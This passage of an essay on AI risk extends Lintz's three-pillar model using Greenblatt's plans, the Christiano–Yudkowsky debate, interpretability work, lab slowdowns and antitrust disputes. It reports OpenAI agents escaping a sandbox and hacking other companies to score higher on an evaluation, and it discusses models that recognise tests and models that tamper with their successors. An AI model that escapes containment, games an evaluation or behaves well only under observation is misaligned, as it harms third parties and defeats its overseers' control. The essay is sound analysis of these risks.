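Barnett and Scher judge every scenario except the halt unacceptably dangerous. The ratings are their own judgements, based mostly on their general descriptions of the scenarios, so a reader who thinks alignment is easier would fill in the first column differently. Barnett and Scher think alignment may take decades to solve, and the halt might have to last as long. They accept that there isn't enough political will for a halt yet, so they mainly ask for what they call an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means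 to stop dangerous projects worldwide if governments decide to. They concede that a halt is hard to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since people would still have to decide how to resume development.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how much political will there turns out to be. He describes four plans and a fifth case with almost no effort at all:

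| Plan | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | Spend about 10 years on safety and develop powerful AI slowly |
| B | The US government | Secure a lead of 1 to 3 years for focused safety work |
| C | A leading AI company | Spend its lead of 2 to 9 months on misalignment, then quickly hand work over to AI systems, perhaps untidily |
| D | A small team in a company that mostly doesn't care | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
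| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. He still thinks most effort should go towards Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

This makes sense if the safer worlds are unlikely. Suppose Plan A has a 5 per cent chance of happening. Removing all its remaining risk would lower the overall chance of takeover by only 0.35 percentage points. Cutting the risk by five points in a world that has a 40 per cent chance of happening would lower the overall chance by two points.

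The same figures also support working on political will. Each percentage point of probability moved from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points, so an advocate who could shift three points would do as much good as the work in the 40 per cent world. Barnett and Scher want people to attempt that shift because they think only a halt is enough. Greenblatt's preference for Plans C and D makes most sense if large shifts are hard to achieve, but he hasn't given up on them. He also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040.

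## Does the model hold when AI arrives gradually?

A reader commenting on Lintz's post asked whether the model holds if people can control the first one or two generations of AGI. They might do this by restricting how they use the systems, by catching most deception with interpretability tools, or because capabilities grow very gradually. Deploying an unaligned AGI would then not mean doom, and survival would depend on factors outside the three pillars. The reader suggested adding the ability to detect and fight power-seeking AI agents, which requires capable governments, international cooperation, surveillance, and cybersecurity good enough to keep rogue agents away from resources and weapons. The reader also suggested adding defences against biological weapons and the sharing of incidents, insights and tools between labs.

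An incident in July 2026 made the suggestion look sensible. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this without human direction, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Once they were out, the harm they could do depended partly on how well other companies had secured their systems, which Lintz's pillars don't address.

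### The critical try

Lintz listed, among his questions for future work, whether the model fits the assumptions of Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. A second commenter tried to answer this using Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, keeping the three pillars but starting from Christiano's assumptions.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects people to face the "first critical try" at AGI with only fragile alignment methods, because simple, robust ones take much longer to find. He compares this to machine learning, where most neural networks relied on complicated, fragile sigmoid functions for decades before researchers discovered that a much simpler function worked far better.

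Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to study, for example, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. But nothing forces anyone to do this work, since companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Christiano concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. In Lintz's terms, most of the extra difficulty falls on deployment decisions and coordination.

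The commenter therefore proposed a narrower premise, that doom follows if the first deployed system capable of taking over is misaligned. Humanity still needs its 100 points, but only by the time that system is deployed. Weaker AI systems might help with alignment research, give convincing demonstrations of the danger, or make takeover harder. They might also cause damage that leaves people less able to respond. As the commenter reads Christiano, all this could delay that point significantly, but not forever.

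Suppose an AI needs a capability score of 100 to take over, the best systems score 60 and gain 20 a year, and researchers at their present pace need two and a half years to solve alignment. AI would then be able to take over in two years, six months before alignment is solved.

| Case | Takeover becomes possible after | Alignment solved after | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
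| Better defences raise the score needed to 120 | 3 years | 2.5 years | None |
| Better defences, but AI doubles the pace of capabilities research | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Better defences, and AI doubles the pace of both kinds of research | 1.5 years | 1.25 years | None |

Christiano expects something like the last row. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly accelerate alignment research, though he grants that this doesn't eliminate the problem. AI may already have doubled the pace at one company. In November 2026 the evaluation non-profit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If alignment research hasn't sped up to match, the third row describes the situation better.

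Lintz replied that his thinking had moved somewhat in this direction since he wrote the post, and he linked to a draft story along similar lines. He agreed that a danger level for capabilities could be an interesting addition. He still found the model useful, and said he might try a rewrite with some extensions, "but probably not very soon". He doesn't seem to have published one.

Even if progress is gradual up to the critical try, the last step may be sudden. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one contributor describes steady, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, unless someone interrupts it. On this view, the disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. If stopping there is hard, the weaker systems won't have much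 time to help.

By 2026 companies had put imperfectly aligned AI into very wide use, and humanity had survived. Under Lintz's weak definition, an AGI that doesn't kill everyone counts as aligned, so his premise is nearly true by definition and survival can't be evidence against it. Under the usual definition, OpenAI's escaped agents were plainly misaligned. But Lintz was writing about systems that nobody could stop, so survival is evidence against his premise only if some of the misaligned systems in use could have taken over. The revised premise explicitly includes that ability, and nothing so far has tested it. A direct test would require running a misaligned system that could take over, so people have to judge in advance how close a system is to being able to do so.

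### Technical alignment

Lintz thought the difficulty of the pillars depended partly on how easy it was to achieve good interpretability. If it was easy, researchers would have a simpler technical problem, leaders could check whether a solution was real, and clear warning signs would help with coordination.

Researchers can now interpret models better than they could in 2022. Anthropic describes techniques for expressing a model's inner workings in plain language, which make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. In one study, its researchers trained its model Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. In another, they found a kind of mental workspace whose contents don't appear in the model's output. A lab leader deciding whether to trust a system would want tools like these.

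Translating a model's computations is still far from the foolproof mind-reading to which Lintz gave 60 points, because a translation can be wrong, and checking it requires an independent way to know what the model was computing.

Some researchers have also set nearer goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that his team now tests its methods on measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems in today's models. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability matters greatly for the critical try, because a misaligned system that recognises tests could behave well in all of them. Nanda's approach makes most sense if Christiano is right that people can learn about stronger systems from experiments on weaker ones, and it would help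 much less if the last step is a jump.

The pillar has not reached strong success, because nobody has a complete solution that every lab could use. As in 2022, whether it has reached partial success depends on whether researchers are working on the right problem. Someone who shares Soares's view of the hard part could still rate the pillar a failure despite all these tools.

### Deployment decisions

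Both OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that they took the risk seriously and could hold back to some extent. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July escape the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its model training.

Anthropic acted without an incident of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for catching misuse. More than 100 staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who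 had already moved.

Amodei's last measure drew the most criticism. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make later models more capable. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Yet in the same essay Amodei recommended a waiting period, required by law, of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times saw the gap as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

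In the scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This puts him on one side of a wider debate over whether the labs should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander wrote against the idea, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin answered him.

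In Lintz's model, the delay lasts only as long as the least patient actor will wait, and Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped alone, the direct delay would be a few months at most, and perhaps nothing if a rival were level with it. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mainly on the second half of the slogan, the hope that a leading company's sacrifice would persuade governments and rivals to stop as well.

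In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But this leaves the judgement with a company that stands to lose a great deal by stopping. In September, when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf (2026) made a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

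Even if these measures are sincere, they aren't enough on their own to stop the pillar from failing, because two careful companies don't make up for a third that is careless.

### Coordination

A week after OpenAI revealed the escape, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. OpenAI supported the idea and hoped to contribute to government-led work alongside other labs and the open-source community.

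The signers asked for the ability to slow down, which is a much smaller request than an actual slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for starting there because, without groundwork, people who later need to coordinate will either be unable to or have to use much worse methods.

Amodei goes further, proposing a federal law that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline resembles the incident sharing that the first commenter wanted to add to Lintz's model, although the commenter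 was thinking of labs.

The 60-to-90-day wait looks short beside the lag of a few months or years that Lintz expects even with partial success on the technical pillar. But over Häggström's six generations, the waits would total roughly 12 to 18 months. That would cover the one-year lag in Lintz's OpenAI story but not the lag of more than two years in his China story.

Even that is generous, because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. The rule would only prevent companies from using a new model to improve its successors, and their engineers could keep working with older models.

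The rule has one advantage over a general slowdown. Anthropic's version restricts only capabilities research, so alignment researchers can use the new model from the first day. If companies could keep the two kinds of research separate, which may be difficult, the wait would shorten the lag as well as postpone the critical try.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. People often suspect proposals like this of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that slows everyone also helps preserve the leader's position. In Lintz's model, though, the same rule could reduce the pressure to deploy early. A company's motives matter less than whether the rule binds it as tightly as its rivals and whether an independent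 body enforces it.

On Lintz's levels, coordination is still closer to failure than to partial success. Amodei himself says six weeks is a substantial delay because the race is so close.

### The antitrust scenario

One of Lintz's eight stories fairly closely anticipated a 2026 dispute. In it, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies form a coalition that is far ahead of everyone else, and its leaders can tell true alignment solutions from false ones. The US government breaks up the coalition for violating antitrust law. One of the former members then deploys an AGI early for fear that the others will, and humanity loses.

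In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit. Four paying users filed it in a federal court in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI down, which made subscriptions less valuable.

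AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

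Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow collective safety work, though they differ in legal protection and oversight. But the question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection.

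In Lintz's story, antitrust law destroys a coalition that already works. The more immediate danger in 2026 is that companies never form one because they fear being sued. Legislation would largely avoid this problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This is a practical reason to prefer a common rule to a private pact, in addition to Gan's finding that a common rule slows the race far more than one lab's caution.

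### Use inside the company

The OpenAI agents that escaped in July were being tested, and nobody had decided to deploy them. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure environment again in September and that the company paused training for a second time. A system capable of taking over could also try to do so during training or testing, before any leader had faced the deployment decision that Lintz's second pillar depends on.

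Ordinary work inside a lab raises the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. Agents now run code themselves and hand over hours of work to other agents, and the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. A misaligned model doing this work could tamper with its successors even if no customer ever used it. In 2025, Lintz expected labs to keep their best models to themselves for longer.

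The pillar still holds if "deployment" covers every decision to give a system new powers, starting with the decision to train it. Amodei's plan is a step in this direction. Anthropic had long asked for risk assessments of commercially released models, and he now wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.

Gradual arrival replaces one large decision with many smaller ones. If a lab makes 100 dangerous decisions and has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right.

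Internal use also makes coordination harder, because rivals and governments can see a public release but not what a company runs on its own servers. In Lintz's DeepMind story, a false report about Microsoft's progress was enough to cause the disaster. Embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees could help if other companies trusted their reports. An evaluator inside Microsoft might have corrected the false report in time.
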